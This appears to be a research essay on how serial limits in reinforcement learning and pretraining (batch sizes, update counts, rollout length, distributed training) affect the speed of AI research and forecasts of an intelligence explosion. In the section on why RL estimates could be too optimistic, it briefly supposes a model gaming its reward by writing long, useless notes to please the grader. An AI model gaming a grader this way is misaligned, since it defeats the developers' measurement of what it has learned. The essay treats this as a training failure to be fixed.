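The largest batch starts slowly, but its ceiling is 3.5 points above that of the 768-rollout batch. Repeated runs suggest a margin of error of about two points. If the starting score was between 0 and 40 per cent, the two curves cross somewhere between 30,000 and 60,000 chip-hours. A team that compared batch sizes for only a few thousand chip-hours would therefore pick the wrong one for a long run. Longer rollouts show the same pattern. Larger batches and longer rollouts both make each update slower, so the settings that give the best final score allow fewer updates per day.

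The curve suggests that, if all updates took about the same time, the model made half of its gain in the first 800 or so of its 7,400 updates and only about 5 per cent in the last 3,700. A company that wants a useful improvement may therefore need far fewer sequential updates than one that wants to get close to the ceiling.

Applying these numbers to a new ability would be risky, because the ceilings hold for one model and one set of training problems, on which the model already had some success. Scout, for example, overtook the smaller model's final score with a sixth as much RL computation. A larger batch also doesn't always reach a higher final reward. *AsyncWebRL* (2026) compares batch sizes of 32 and 128 for an agent that uses websites. The small batch was several hours ahead at first, but the two runs met after about ten hours and ended at about the same reward. Both runs used the same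 learning rate, which may have held back the larger batch, as it did in Tencent's experiments.

### Dividing a fixed budget

A lab that can afford only a certain number of rollouts has to decide how many of them to run in parallel. With P problems per update, n rollouts of each problem and K updates, the total is

C = P × n × K.

Suppose a lab can pay for 8.4 million rollouts and uses 32 problems per update. With 64 rollouts per problem, it can make 4,096 updates, but with 512 rollouts per problem it can make only 512 updates. *IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) looked for the best balance between rollouts per problem and number of updates, in experiments that took about 120,000 chip-hours. The main model attempted an easy set of mathematics problems, which it initially solved 30 to 60 per cent of the time, and a hard set, which it solved at most about 6 per cent of the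 time.

As the budget grew, the best number of rollouts per problem rose and then levelled off. On the easy problems, it levelled off at about 512, and using 2,048 brought no improvement. The number of different problems per update mattered much less. Varying it changed the score on the easy set by about 2 per cent, compared with about 9 per cent for rollouts per problem. Two other models also did better with more rollouts per problem when the budget was large.

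This result goes beyond the critical-batch-size formula, which implies that a lab with a fixed budget and no deadline should choose small batches and many updates. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, however, runs with few rollouts per problem improved quickly at first and then got stuck at a lower score. They explain this by interference between problems, where an update that helps with one can make the model worse at another. After training with eight rollouts per problem, the model almost always failed some problems it had solved at least 30 per cent of the time at the start. Using more rollouts per problem spread the improvement more evenly across problems.

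On the hard problems, fewer rollouts per problem and more updates worked better. This is some of the best evidence that difficult learning needs more sequential steps. According to the noise argument, the opposite should have worked better, because larger batches are more useful when successes are rare. Cheng and colleagues found that with large groups of rollouts, much of the budget went to problems the model never solved. Smaller groups left more of the budget for further updates on problems where the model was beginning to succeed.

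The best choice also depends on the goal. On the hard set, larger groups helped most with getting at least one of four attempts right, while smaller groups were enough to get all four right. Parallel rollouts therefore helped the model solve more problems, and more updates helped it solve them reliably.

Cheng and colleagues compared runs with equal numbers of rollouts, so their results don't give the fastest way to train. A company with spare chips might use more rollouts per update than is efficient to finish sooner. Cheng and colleagues also used slightly different training recipes for the easy and hard runs, though they report that this did not change the overall pattern.

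### How slow hardware reduces the number of updates

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about the hardware behind AI, argues that the type of chip can also limit the number of updates. A very large model may not fit on one older server, so several servers have to share it and exchange data for every token, which makes each rollout take longer. A lab can keep its chips busy by running many rollouts at once, but then each update uses a larger batch and fewer updates fit into a few months. Newer systems such as Nvidia's NVL72, which closely connects 72 chips, can hold much larger models and generate text faster.

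Nesov concludes from this that a company with early access to new hardware could have a large model ready by the time it has enough of that hardware to offer the model to the public. The first part of a new generation of hardware usually comes online several months to a year before the rest. That part may be too small to serve the model to all of the company's users, but it could already train the model with RL.

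Nesov estimates both the interval of several months to a year and the size of about six trillion parameters in his example about xAI and OpenAI in January 2026. He says the effect on the number of updates "could also be important" but does not calculate it.

As an invented example, suppose the longest rollouts have 100,000 tokens, and the older hardware generates 25 tokens per second while the newer generates 100. With synchronous training, 90 days allow at most about 1,900 updates on the older hardware and 7,800 on the newer. If the policy can learn from rollouts up to eight updates old, the older hardware allows up to about 17,500.

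Whether such a limit matters depends on how many updates the run needs. ScaleRL's eight-billion-parameter model made most of its gain in fewer than 1,900 updates. Its larger batch led to a better final score, so having to use large batches is not always a disadvantage. Nesov's argument applies most strongly to very long tasks and to difficult skills, for which Cheng and colleagues found more updates worthwhile.

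### Training on distant and mixed machines

RL makes better use of scattered hardware than pretraining in one respect, because the machines that generate rollouts don't need to exchange data with one another. They need the current weights from time to time, and they send back finished text, which is much smaller than the weights. Senghaas and colleagues at Prime Intellect ran each generating server independently and found that output grew in proportion to the number of servers.

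INTELLECT-2 tested this over long distances. Jaghouar and colleagues kept the trainer on one cluster they controlled, while contributors generated the rollouts on whatever machines they had. One step of the run with shorter answers worked as follows:

1. The trainer sent out the new weights, 62 gigabytes in all, through relay servers. This took about 14 minutes on average.
2. The contributors' machines generated rollouts. About 22 minutes after the transfer, enough checked rollouts had arrived for a batch of 4,096.
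3. The trainer made eight updates from this batch, which took another 22 minutes.

The three stages would take 58 minutes if run one after another. Jaghouar and colleagues ran them at the same time by training on rollouts at least two steps old, so a step took about 22 minutes and the trainer was rarely idle. In a separate test on a smaller model, rollouts up to four steps old gave the same learning curve as fresh ones.

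Strangers who contribute machines to a training run could save money by secretly running a smaller model or ending rollouts early, a problem that a company's own cluster doesn't have. The contributors' software therefore recorded traces of the computation, and trusted machines recomputed a sample to check them. The check usually took less than a minute, and recording the traces slowed generation by about 1 per cent.

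The model improved only slightly, from 76.6 to 78.8 per cent on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest and from 64.8 to 64.9 per cent on AIME 2025. It had already been through a lot of RL before this run, so there may have been little left to gain. The run is good evidence that the system works, but we can infer little from it about how much a model can learn this way.

Such slow connections would delay pretraining far more. In ordinary data-parallel training, the chips have to combine their gradients after every update, and the gradients of a 32-billion-parameter model take up about as much space as its weights. If each of Olmo 3's 690,000 updates had needed a 14-minute transfer, the transfers alone would have taken 18 years. A method called DiLoCo lets each site make many updates before combining results with the others, which can cut communication by up to a factor of 100. Even a 100-fold cut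 would leave 67 days of transfers. Jaghouar and colleagues expect communication to become the main limit again as models grow, because some of it forces the chips to wait.

In INTELLECT-2, generating rollouts used about 4.5 times as much computation as training, so more than 80 per cent of the work could happen far from the trainer. This makes it easier for a company to find enough chips, since it can use older machines and spread the work across several data centres. But distant machines can't shorten an individual rollout, and slow ones make it longer. The extra machines add rollouts to each update, which helps only as long as larger batches are useful.

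### The serial limit on pretraining

Pretraining can't use an unlimited number of chips either. At the speed that Ettinger and colleagues report, doubling the chips from 512 to 1,024 would cut the time for an update of Olmo 3 from about eight seconds to four. But a batch of eight million tokens contains only about a thousand sequences of the length they used, or about one for each of the 1,024 chips. To go much further, the team would have had to enlarge the batch or divide single sequences and layers among several chips, which requires more communication.

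The critical batch size measured on earlier Olmo models was about 17 million tokens, roughly twice the batch size Olmo 3 used. A batch of 16 million tokens would cut the run to about 345,000 updates. Even at one second per update, the run would last four days. Each update always takes some time, because the layers run in order and even short messages between chips take time to arrive.

The square-root law for the critical batch size implies that a run on a hundred times as much text would take at least 40 days at the same speed. Training also takes longer with a smaller batch. The seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model used batches of four million tokens and needed about 1.5 million updates, more than twice as many as the larger model.

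### Which kind of training is harder to parallelise

The answer differs between the meanings of the phrase:

| Meaning | Harder for | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| More updates in sequence | Pretraining, in published runs | Hundreds of thousands of updates, compared with at most 7,400 in the RL runs here |
| A longer minimum time per update | RL | Synchronous updates must wait for the longest rollout |
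| More idle hardware | RL | Olmo's RL trainer waited 75% of the time, though better software reduces such waits |
| Too few suitable tasks for large batches | RL | With only 500 problems, 512 rollouts per problem led to overfitting in Cheng and colleagues' tests |
| Machines must be close together | Pretraining | Chips have to exchange gradients often, while generating machines can work independently |
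| Less learning per unit of computation | RL | A pass-or-fail reward gives at most one bit per rollout, though this is a cost and not a limit on parallelism |

The first two rows together determine the minimum length of a run, which depends most on how long each task takes. With rollouts of 14,000 tokens at 100 tokens per second, and a policy that can learn from data eight updates old, ScaleRL's 7,400 updates would need at least 1.3 days. That minimum is shorter than the four days in the pretraining example. If every rollout took eight hours, the same number of updates would need at least 274 days.

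## How sequential training limits the speed of AI research

A company with enough chips can do all the training runs in a research programme at once if the runs don't depend on one another. But researchers often can't design the next experiment until they have seen the result of the last one. In that case, the time each run takes limits how fast they can work.

How well a single run parallelises also affects what a company can do with a fixed number of chips. Suppose a company has 4,000 chips and plans four runs of 4,000 chip-weeks each. If it gives each run 1,000 chips, all four results arrive after four weeks. If it puts all 4,000 chips on one run at a time, a result arrives every week, and the company can use each one to improve the design of the next run. Both plans use the same total computation and finish on the same date. But the sequential plan works only if a run can use 4,000 chips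 as efficiently as 1,000. If long rollouts prevent that, the company has to do the runs side by side, and none of them can benefit from the others.

### The usual research equation

Most economic models of AI progress ignore individual runs. They treat research as a flow of effort that steadily improves AI software, meaning the algorithms, data and training methods that get more ability out of the same chips. In *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation and its economic effects, the equation is

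growth rate of software efficiency = θ × S^(−φ) × I^λ.

S is the current efficiency, I is the research input, and θ is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent φ describes how much harder further gains become as software improves. The exponent λ describes how much progress speeds up when more research happens at the same time. It is usually below one, so doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the speed.

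With λ = 0.5, ten times the researchers make progress √10, or 3.2, times as fast. Other values give:

| λ | 10 times the researchers | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as fast | 10 | 32 |
| 0.6 | 4.0 | 16 | 63 |
| 0.7 | 5.0 | 25 | 126 |

Economists call this loss "stepping on toes". Researchers repeat one another's work, spend time coordinating and wait for results. When a field grows quickly, the average recruit may also be less able. A single number represents all these causes, and nobody has measured it well for AI. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, use 0.6 but know of no good evidence for that value.

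AI systems that do research may lose less productivity to coordination than human researchers do. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) expect these systems to coordinate more easily because a company can copy one that already knows the plan and let all the copies share one database.

Even so, today's agents repeat a lot of work. *AgentRxiv* (2025) compared one automated laboratory with three that worked in parallel and shared their papers. Each laboratory wrote 40 papers. The three cost $280 in total and took between 42 and 64 hours, while the single one cost $92 and took 51 hours. The three reached the same levels of performance sooner, but did much redundant work. Each paper took little more than an hour, so long training runs can't explain the redundancy.

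The equation matters most once AI does the research itself. Better software then also means more researchers, because the same chips can run more copies of the AI. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares these efficiency gains to population growth. Without them, the number of automated researchers stays fixed, and in this kind of model a fixed number can't sustain exponential growth, because each improvement is harder to find than the last. Growth can speed up if efficiency gains add researchers fast enough to outweigh the increasing difficulty.

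### Trammell's ceiling on parallel research

With any λ above zero, the equation allows unlimited speed, given enough researchers. At λ = 0.5, a company could go a thousand times as fast with a million times as many researchers. Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, considers this implausible. He gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, build them and test them, probably several times over.

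Trammell's paper *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D* and his summary for Epoch therefore add another quantity, which he calls parallelisation technology. It covers whatever lets researchers divide their work, carry out the parts at the same time and put the results together. A simulator of the factory would count, since engineers could test many changes in it at once. So would Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of AI agents. Effective research input is then the smaller of two amounts:

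E = min(R, P),

where R is the research input that a company has and P is the most that it can usefully employ at once. When P is the smaller, further researchers add nothing until P improves. P isn't a permanent limit, because better tools raise it, but developing those tools is also research.

What happens after full automation depends on how fast P grows:

- If P grows at least as fast as R, the ceiling never matters and the usual model holds.
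- If P grows faster than technology in general but more slowly than R, progress still accelerates without limit, but takes longer to do so.
- If P grows only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once, but the rate doesn't keep rising.

A simplified calculation shows how much this can matter. Let T be the level of technology, measured so that growth stays steady when effective research input rises in proportion to T. The growth rate is then proportional to (E/T)^λ. Suppose that λ is 0.5, that R and P start out equal, and that a tenfold improvement in technology gives a company a hundred times the automated researchers. All these values are invented:

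| Increase in P | Increase in effective research input | Growth rate compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 100-fold or more | 100-fold | 3.2 times as high |
| 30-fold | 30-fold | 1.7 times as high |
| 10-fold | 10-fold | the same |

In the last row, nine tenths of the new researchers make no difference.

Trammell gives two reasons why P is finite for AI research. One is the serial depth of experiments, which more chips can't reduce. The other is coordination. A million AI researchers help only if they can make plans that don't overlap, learn from one another's results and divide up the promising directions.

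Trammell thinks coordination may improve a lot in one jump when AI takes over research, because new copies start with the same knowledge and don't need years of training. But identical copies share blind spots. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr, though he expects developers will eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones.

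No such jump is expected for serial depth. Copying a researcher doesn't shorten an eight-hour rollout, so as coordination improves, the length of experiments should account for more of the remaining delay. The difference between RL and pretraining would enter Trammell's model here, but he treats all training runs alike.

Trammell's argument is convincing against unlimited extrapolation, but it doesn't show that the ceiling is close. He thinks a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter limit, and he doesn't claim that parallelisation will necessarily delay an intelligence explosion. AI could also speed up research by making each researcher cleverer, without increasing their number. To find the ceiling, he proposes giving ever larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and a fixed time to work on it. The point at which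 extra agents mostly repeat work would show how high P is, and repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how fast P can rise.

### Whether more thinking can replace computation

Research input consists of thinking and of computation for experiments. Davidson and Houlden, whose work appeared at the research organisation Forethought, combine the two by multiplication:

speed of software progress ∝ labour^0.5 × computation^0.5.

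They consider a company that replaces each researcher with 30 AI copies of equal ability, each thinking 30 times as fast, while its computation for experiments stays the same. With λ = 0.6, the 30-fold increase in copies multiplies the speed of progress by 30^(0.5 × 0.6), or 2.8. The 30-fold increase in thinking speed multiplies it by 30^0.5, or 5.5, because λ applies only to the number of copies. Together, the two increases make progress 15 times as fast.

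Fast thinking is more useful than extra copies here because a fast researcher finishes a chain of reasoning sooner and doesn't need to coordinate with anyone. But fast thinking doesn't shorten a training run, and the formula doesn't account for this. Davidson and Houlden state that they assume an elasticity of substitution of 1, which in practice means that enough thinking can make up for any shortage of computation.

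A different assumption gives a very different answer. Suppose that research alternates between thinking and waiting for experiments, that each takes half the time, and that thinking can't shorten the experiments. By Amdahl's law, if thinking takes a 900th of the time it used to, the whole project becomes

1 / (0.5/900 + 0.5) = 1.998

times as fast. The multiplication formula, without the penalty for extra copies, gives √900, or 30.

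The available estimates can't settle which is nearer the truth. Ryan Greenblatt, relying on guesses and a few poll questions, thinks that researchers would progress about 2.5 times more slowly with a tenth of the computation. Since 2.5 is 10^0.4, he gives computation an exponent of 0.4 and labour 0.6. But the same answer also fits Amdahl's law, if experiments take one sixth of the time at present and would take ten times as long with a tenth of the chips:

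5/6 + 10 × 1/6 = 2.5.

Greenblatt's exponents imply that 900 times the labour would make progress 59 times as fast, again ignoring the penalty for copies. Under Amdahl's law, progress can never become more than six times as fast. The effect of losing nine tenths of its chips is therefore a poor guide to what a company could do with hundreds of times as many researchers.

The estimates also differ in their starting point. In interviews for the *AI 2027* scenario, cited by Davidson and Houlden, researchers expected that having a tenth of the computation would slow progress by only 40 per cent. That corresponds to an exponent of about 0.22, around half of Greenblatt's. With fewer chips, researchers could run fewer experiments or wait longer for each one, and none of these figures separates the two effects. If a run is already close to its serial limit, extra chips would only increase the number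 of experiments.

The AI Futures Model, from the group that wrote *AI 2027*, breaks research down further. It estimates when AI will be able to take over all of a company's coding by extending the trend in METR's time horizons. Coding labour and computation together determine how many experiments the company can run, and "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments, determines how much it learns from them. Better taste can partly compensate for slow runs, because a researcher who chooses experiments well needs fewer of them.

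The model measures AI systems by effective compute, the computation used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the software. A ten-day run on 10,000 chips and a hundred-day run on 1,000 chips have the same effective compute, although a researcher would wait ten times as long for the second. Effective compute also doesn't depend on how much of the computation went into RL.

### What AI researchers expect

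Both formulas are probably wrong, because good researchers can avoid some experiments and shrink others. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies about how far this could go. They were again asked to imagine 30 copies of every employee, each thinking 30 times as fast, but with computing power still growing at its recent rate.

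Most of the five named the running time of experiments as the main limit. Their estimates differed widely:

| Researcher | One past project | AI progress as a whole | Gain from smaller experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times as fast | 3 years' progress in 2; 30 years' in 10 | 5% |
| 2 | 2–10 times | 5 years' in 18 months | More than from removing all bugs |
| 3 | 8–11 times, possibly far more | 60 years' in 3 | 10 times as fast |
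| 4 | 10 times | 3 years' in about 4 months; 10 years' in 3 or 4 | "Massively" faster |
| 5 | No estimate | 3 years' in 1; 10 years' in 1 or 2 | 15–20% |

The gains in the last column apply only to the experimental part of a project, but they explain much of the disagreement. Researchers 3 and 4 expected the most from smaller experiments and also the largest gains for a single project, while Researcher 1 expected little of both. How much automated thinking can speed up research seems to depend heavily on whether a small, quick run can stand in for a long one.

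Small experiments would gain most from automation because writing the code is most of their cost. The largest runs already lose little time to bugs, since companies test the code at small scale first. RL experiments tend to have more bugs than others, so they would benefit more if AI could remove the bugs. This was the only specific difference between RL and other training that came up, and it affects the work before a run, not how long the run takes.

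The interviews took place in March 2024, months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. Researchers then had less reason to think about long RL runs, and one said that fine-tuning, the adjustment of a model after pretraining, used quite a small share of computation. The sample was also very small and came from the interviewers' own contacts, mostly people who expected rapid progress.

### Training time in forecasts of an intelligence explosion

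Eth and Davidson examine whether AI that does all AI research could improve itself faster and faster on a fixed set of chips. They treat months-long training runs and the fixed amount of computation for experiments as the two main obstacles. If each generation of AI can design only a somewhat better successor, and every successor needs months of training, progress can't become very fast.

They see several ways round this limit. Companies could improve existing models with better prompts, better surrounding software or short fine-tuning. Companies might also learn to modify parts of a trained model directly, or find an approach that needs less training. They could also use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. If algorithms became 30 times as efficient, a company could cut training time to a third and still have a tenfold gain left for a more capable model.

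If each run takes a fraction k of the time of the one before, any number of runs fits into

(length of the first run) / (1 − k).

For a first run of two months, this comes to 20 months when k = 0.9 and eight months when k = 0.75. Eth and Davidson conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion but not prevent it.

The sum stays finite only because the runs can become arbitrarily short. Suppose the first run takes 60 days and k is 0.75, but sequential steps keep any run from taking less than ten days. The eighth run and all later ones then take ten days each. Twenty runs take 338 days, compared with 239 without that minimum, and fifty take 638, compared with 240. Progress can still be fast, but its pace now depends on how much each run adds.

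An efficiency gain also doesn't always make a run shorter. If a new algorithm needs a third as many sequential updates, the run can finish in a third of the time. But if it needs the same number of updates and a third as many rollouts in each, computation falls to a third, while each update still has to wait for its longest rollout, which takes as long as before. In RL on long tasks, an improvement could therefore make a run much less expensive without making it much shorter.

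#### Forethought's estimates of the delay

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) assumes that a leading training run usually lasts about three months. Its central estimate is that, without retraining, software must double in quality about five times before the pace of progress doubles. With retraining, training runs must also become half as long to keep up, which uses one more doubling of software quality. Doubling the pace therefore takes six doublings instead of five, or about 20 per cent more time.

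Simple spreadsheet models gave a much longer delay, because they assumed that AI takes over research suddenly, before companies have shortened their runs. The table shows how many months pass before software becomes infinitely good, which stands for some unknown real limit:

| Strength of the feedback loop | No retraining | First run of 100 days | First run of 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 8 months | 27 months | 16 months |
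| Medium | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| Strong | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

Retraining makes the explosion take about three times as long if the first training run takes 100 days, and about twice as long if it takes 30. The delays come partly from waiting and partly because half of the computation in the models with retraining goes into training, which leaves only half for finding better algorithms. Without retraining, all of it goes into algorithms. Training in the models continues without a break and each improvement is added immediately, so a run has no minimum length.

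Forethought's 20 per cent estimate assumes that companies can parallelise training enough to halve its length. If they can't, Forethought says, retraining could slow an intelligence explosion much more.

Davidson and Houlden use the same rule in a variant of their main model, and it changes their headline probabilities by no more than two percentage points. Either way, they estimate a nearly 60 per cent chance that at least three years of progress would happen within one year. Their median estimate is that full automation would at first make software progress eight times as fast. If training has to speed up equally, a three-month run must shrink to 11 days, or to less than three days at the upper end of their range, a 32-fold speedup.

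A run like ScaleRL's would take at least 1.3 days, so RL on short tasks could meet even that target. Pretraining would narrowly miss it, since it would take at least about four days. But the same number of RL updates on eight-hour tasks would take most of a year, and the rule would then fail completely unless the run needed far fewer updates or the company could train on shorter tasks.

These works make the following assumptions about training time:

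| Work | Length of a run | RL and pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Trammell | No figure; serial depth helps set the ceiling | Not separate |
| Eth and Davidson | Two months at first in an example, then shorter | Long pretraining and shorter fine-tuning, but only one length in the calculation |
| Forethought, on retraining | 100 or 30 days at first | Not separate |
| Davidson and Houlden | Part of the initial speedup; in a variant, halves when the pace doubles | Not separate |
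| Forethought, interviews | No fixed length | RL has more bugs |

Greenblatt's split doesn't include a run length either. Eth and Davidson noticed in early 2025 that fine-tuning was becoming longer and more important to models' abilities, but they had no separate estimate for it. These forecasts could be too fast if long-task RL becomes the main source of new abilities. They could be too slow if companies get most improvements from short RL runs on a model they have already pretrained, because they would rarely need to repeat the three months of training.

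New RL runs may also need new environments, which take time to prepare. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* responds to the objection that companies would need millions of recordings of every job, which could take years to collect, by arguing that software progress means needing less data and computation for the same ability. It expects progress to slow above human level, because AI would have to produce better data than people can supply, but notes that RL can already produce data of superhuman quality.

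### How run length changes the number of research cycles

Suppose a team needs ten days to analyse a result and design the next experiment, and the run takes 20 days. Each cycle lasts 30 days, so the team completes about 12 a year. If runs grow to 50 days, it completes about six.

The longer its training runs, the less a company gains from faster analysis and design. If AI does this work 30 times as fast, it takes eight hours instead of ten days. With 20-day runs, the number of cycles then rises from 12 to 18 a year, an increase of about half. With 50-day runs, it rises from six to just over seven, an increase of about a fifth.

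Smaller experiments can reverse most of this loss. Suppose that a small run takes one day and gives the same answer as a full one for certain questions. The table shows how many cycles the automated team completes in a year, one after another:

| Cycles that need a full run | Full run of 20 days | Full run of 50 days |
|---|---|---|
| All | 18 | 7 |
| Half | 34 | 14 |
| One in ten | 113 | 59 |

A team with 50-day runs that can answer nine out of ten questions with small-scale experiments completes more than three times as many cycles as a team with 20-day runs that needs a full-scale run for every question. Overlapping other work with training also helps, since people and AI can keep improving software while the next model trains, as Forethought's retraining note points out.

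There is good evidence that small pretraining runs can predict large ones. Eth and Davidson note that OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computation. Such predictions let researchers compare many designs with little computation before they commit to a long run. But one of the researchers in Forethought's interviews pointed out that some methods work only at large scale. Learning from human feedback, for example, might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2, even though it works for GPT-3 and GPT-4.

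The evidence is thinner for RL. ScaleRL's curves predicted the rest of a run from its first third or half. That cuts the waiting time two- or threefold, far less than a thousandfold saving in computation might. Small RL experiments are also harder to design, because a small model may never succeed at the tasks that matter for a large one and so get no useful rewards. Researchers can use shorter tasks instead, but a method that works on ten-minute tasks may fail on eight-hour ones, for example because it handles old data badly. In the table's terms, RL on long tasks probably needs more full runs, and each takes longer.

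More chips let a team test many ideas in each cycle. Suppose ten changes to a training method would each make it 10 per cent more efficient. If the changes are independent, the team can test all ten at once in 50 days and combine them in a second 50-day run, making the method 2.6 times as efficient after 100 days. If each change works only once the previous one is in place, the same gain takes ten runs and 500 days. In his paper, Trammell suggests looking at the history of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, to see which improvements people could have found at the same time and which had to wait for others. A similar history of RL methods would be more useful here, because the contest involves only pretraining.

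## What moving researchers onto a blocked capability can achieve

A blocked capability is an ability that models lack because nobody has the right method, data or environments for it, so more of the existing training doesn't help. A company can move researchers onto it from other projects. The time this saves depends on how much of the work the newcomers can share and how much must wait for earlier results.

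Learning on the job, which researchers call continual learning, is a useful example. A language model's weights normally stay fixed after release, so although it can read notes about last week's work, it doesn't improve through months of practice as a new employee does. Continual learning is hard to train with RL because a model can show that it has learned from experience only over a long series of tasks.

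### The stages of a project

The team must first find out why models fail. A model that repeats last week's mistake may never have made a note of it, or may have made a note and not read it. These failures need different training. Researchers and AI agents can test several explanations at once on an existing model, but they may not discover that a diagnosis is wrong until the training based on it fails.

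The researchers next need to build environments and graders. Ordinary coding tasks are of little use because a model can solve them without having learned anything from earlier ones. A suitable environment might contain forty repair jobs on one company's software, where a fault in the third job explains another in the thirtieth. The grader should compare the model's scores on later jobs with those of a copy that starts at the same job without having done the earlier ones. Otherwise, a model that is already good at repairs earns as much reward as one that learns.

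Different teams can build different series of jobs at the same time, so this stage gains the most from extra staff. Money helps too. In Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt calculates that $1 billion, about a thirtieth of what he thought OpenAI might spend in 2025, would buy a million environments at $1,000 each.

The team then runs small experiments to compare ways of training. With more chips it can run more experiments at once, but each round builds on the results of the last. A series of five jobs gives a quick answer, though a method that works over five jobs may fail over forty.

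Extra people can do less to shorten the large RL run than any other stage. If each repair takes half an hour, a series of forty takes 20 hours. If the trainer waits for complete series and accepts rollouts up to eight updates old, 100 updates take at least nine days and 1,000 take at least 93. The trainer could instead use each repair as soon as the grader has scored it, similar to how OpenAI trained its Dota agents on unfinished games. But a note written during the third repair may not help until the thirtieth, so a critic would have to estimate its value in advance.

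Continual learning may also increase the computing resources needed for generation, because extra rollouts require few additional resources only while they share the same weights. If each copy of the model learns by changing its own weights, most of this saving is lost. Giving each copy a small set of extra weights and leaving the rest unchanged would preserve much of it.

Finally, the team has to evaluate the result. It can run hundreds of test series in parallel, each taking 20 hours, but a trial in real workplaces takes weeks no matter how many workplaces take part.

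AI agents can help more with building environments and running small experiments than with the initial diagnosis, which depends more on judgement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* distinguishes between carrying out a task that someone else has specified, working out how to reach a goal, and deciding which problems are worth solving. Building environments and running small experiments involve many tasks of the first kind, and Claude already writes a large part of Anthropic's code.

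The table divides an imaginary ten-month project into work that people can share and work that has to happen in order. All the durations are invented.

| Stage | What researchers and AI agents can do | What extra chips can do | Months that divide | Months that don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the cause | Test explanations side by side | Little | 1 | 0.5 |
| Build environments and graders | Build and check many at once | Run trial attempts to expose flaws | 3 | 0 |
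| Small experiments | Prepare and analyse more of them | Run more at once | 1.5 | 1 |
| Large RL run | Fix faults | Shorten updates until the longest rollouts set the pace | 0 | 2 |
| Evaluation | Design tests and study failures | Run many test series at once | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total | | | 6 | 4 |

### Ten months with ten times the staff

If the company puts n times as many people on the project, it takes

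4 + 6 / n^λ months.

The exponent λ in the usual research equation is 1 if the work divides perfectly and lower if people get in one another's way. The table also shows the effect of halving the part of the work that can't be divided, for example by cutting the large run from two months to two weeks and the waits between small experiments from one month to two weeks.

| Staff | Four serial months, λ = 1 | Four serial months, λ = 0.5 | Two serial months, λ = 1 | Two serial months, λ = 0.5 |
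|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original team | 10 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| 10 times | 4.6 | 5.9 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| 100 times | 4.1 | 4.6 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| Unlimited | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Multiplying the staff by ten saves a lot of time, even at λ = 0.5, but going from ten times to a hundred times saves only another 1.3 months. The original plan takes at least four months however many people work on it, because four months of the work is serial. If the serial part is cut to two months, a tenfold team at λ = 0.5 needs 3.9 months, slightly less than an unlimited team would need for the original plan. Shorter runs are therefore worth more to a company that has already moved many people than to one that hasn't.

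The four months could shrink or grow. Better researchers may need fewer rounds of experiments, and the length of the RL run depends heavily on the number of updates. If 100 updates of the 20-hour series are enough, extra chips could cut the run from two months to nine days, and the serial part would fall to about 2.3 months. If the model needs 1,000 updates, the run takes three months even with unlimited chips, and the serial part grows to about five months.

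### What the other projects lose

The calculation assumes that the newcomers have enough chips. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computation^0.45. By that formula, having ten times as many researchers makes progress about 3.5 times as fast if the number of chips stays the same, and ten times as fast if the chips also increase tenfold. Researchers can therefore achieve much more if they bring the chips from their old projects, but those projects then stop.

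In an essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt explains why such moves may do little for AI progress as a whole. Some people expected a sudden jump once companies replaced their poor RL environments with good ones. He replies that better environments had already contributed much of the progress of late 2024 and 2025, so further improvements are part of the existing trend. He sees a steady trend as the sum of many hard-won advances, most of which seem huge to the people working on them. Companies also shift effort between areas all the time, and when a company puts more people on environments, it takes them from work that was probably almost as useful.

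This argument is about overall progress, so a company can still gain one particular ability quickly if it accepts slower progress elsewhere. The argument would fail if one area were much more valuable than the rest and companies had neglected it. Greenblatt considers this possible but not well supported by public evidence.

The record since then is mixed. In early 2025, Greenblatt had seen reasonably strong arguments that a large increase in RL could give models an eight-hour time horizon on METR's tests by that August. Progress was only somewhat faster than before, which supports his later caution about sudden jumps. But he also expected a fairly steady pace from then on, with models completing month-long tasks at a 50% success rate in about three years. With a horizon of a working week in 2026 and a doubling time of 3.6 months, they would reach that level by about the middle of 2027. Progress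 did rise well above the old trend, although better environments may not have been the cause.

### Why RL could make such estimates too optimistic

The ten-month plan depends on its one large run succeeding. If the model instead learns to please the grader by writing long, useless notes, the team must repair the grader and train again, which adds at least two months regardless of the team's size. With ten times the staff at λ = 0.5, a single failed run raises the total from 5.9 months to 7.9. Greenblatt thinks companies often get something wrong in their largest runs, because they have only one or a few attempts at each scale before moving on to a bigger one.

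Small experiments can prevent some of these failures, but they can also mislead. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a change to a model's design that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and four times as efficient at 10^25. A team that tested it only at the smaller scale might drop it. Davidson thinks such effects barely weaken the case for an intelligence explosion, because companies probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months. That may be right for progress as a whole, but a team testing one idea may still have to wait for a large run to learn whether it works.

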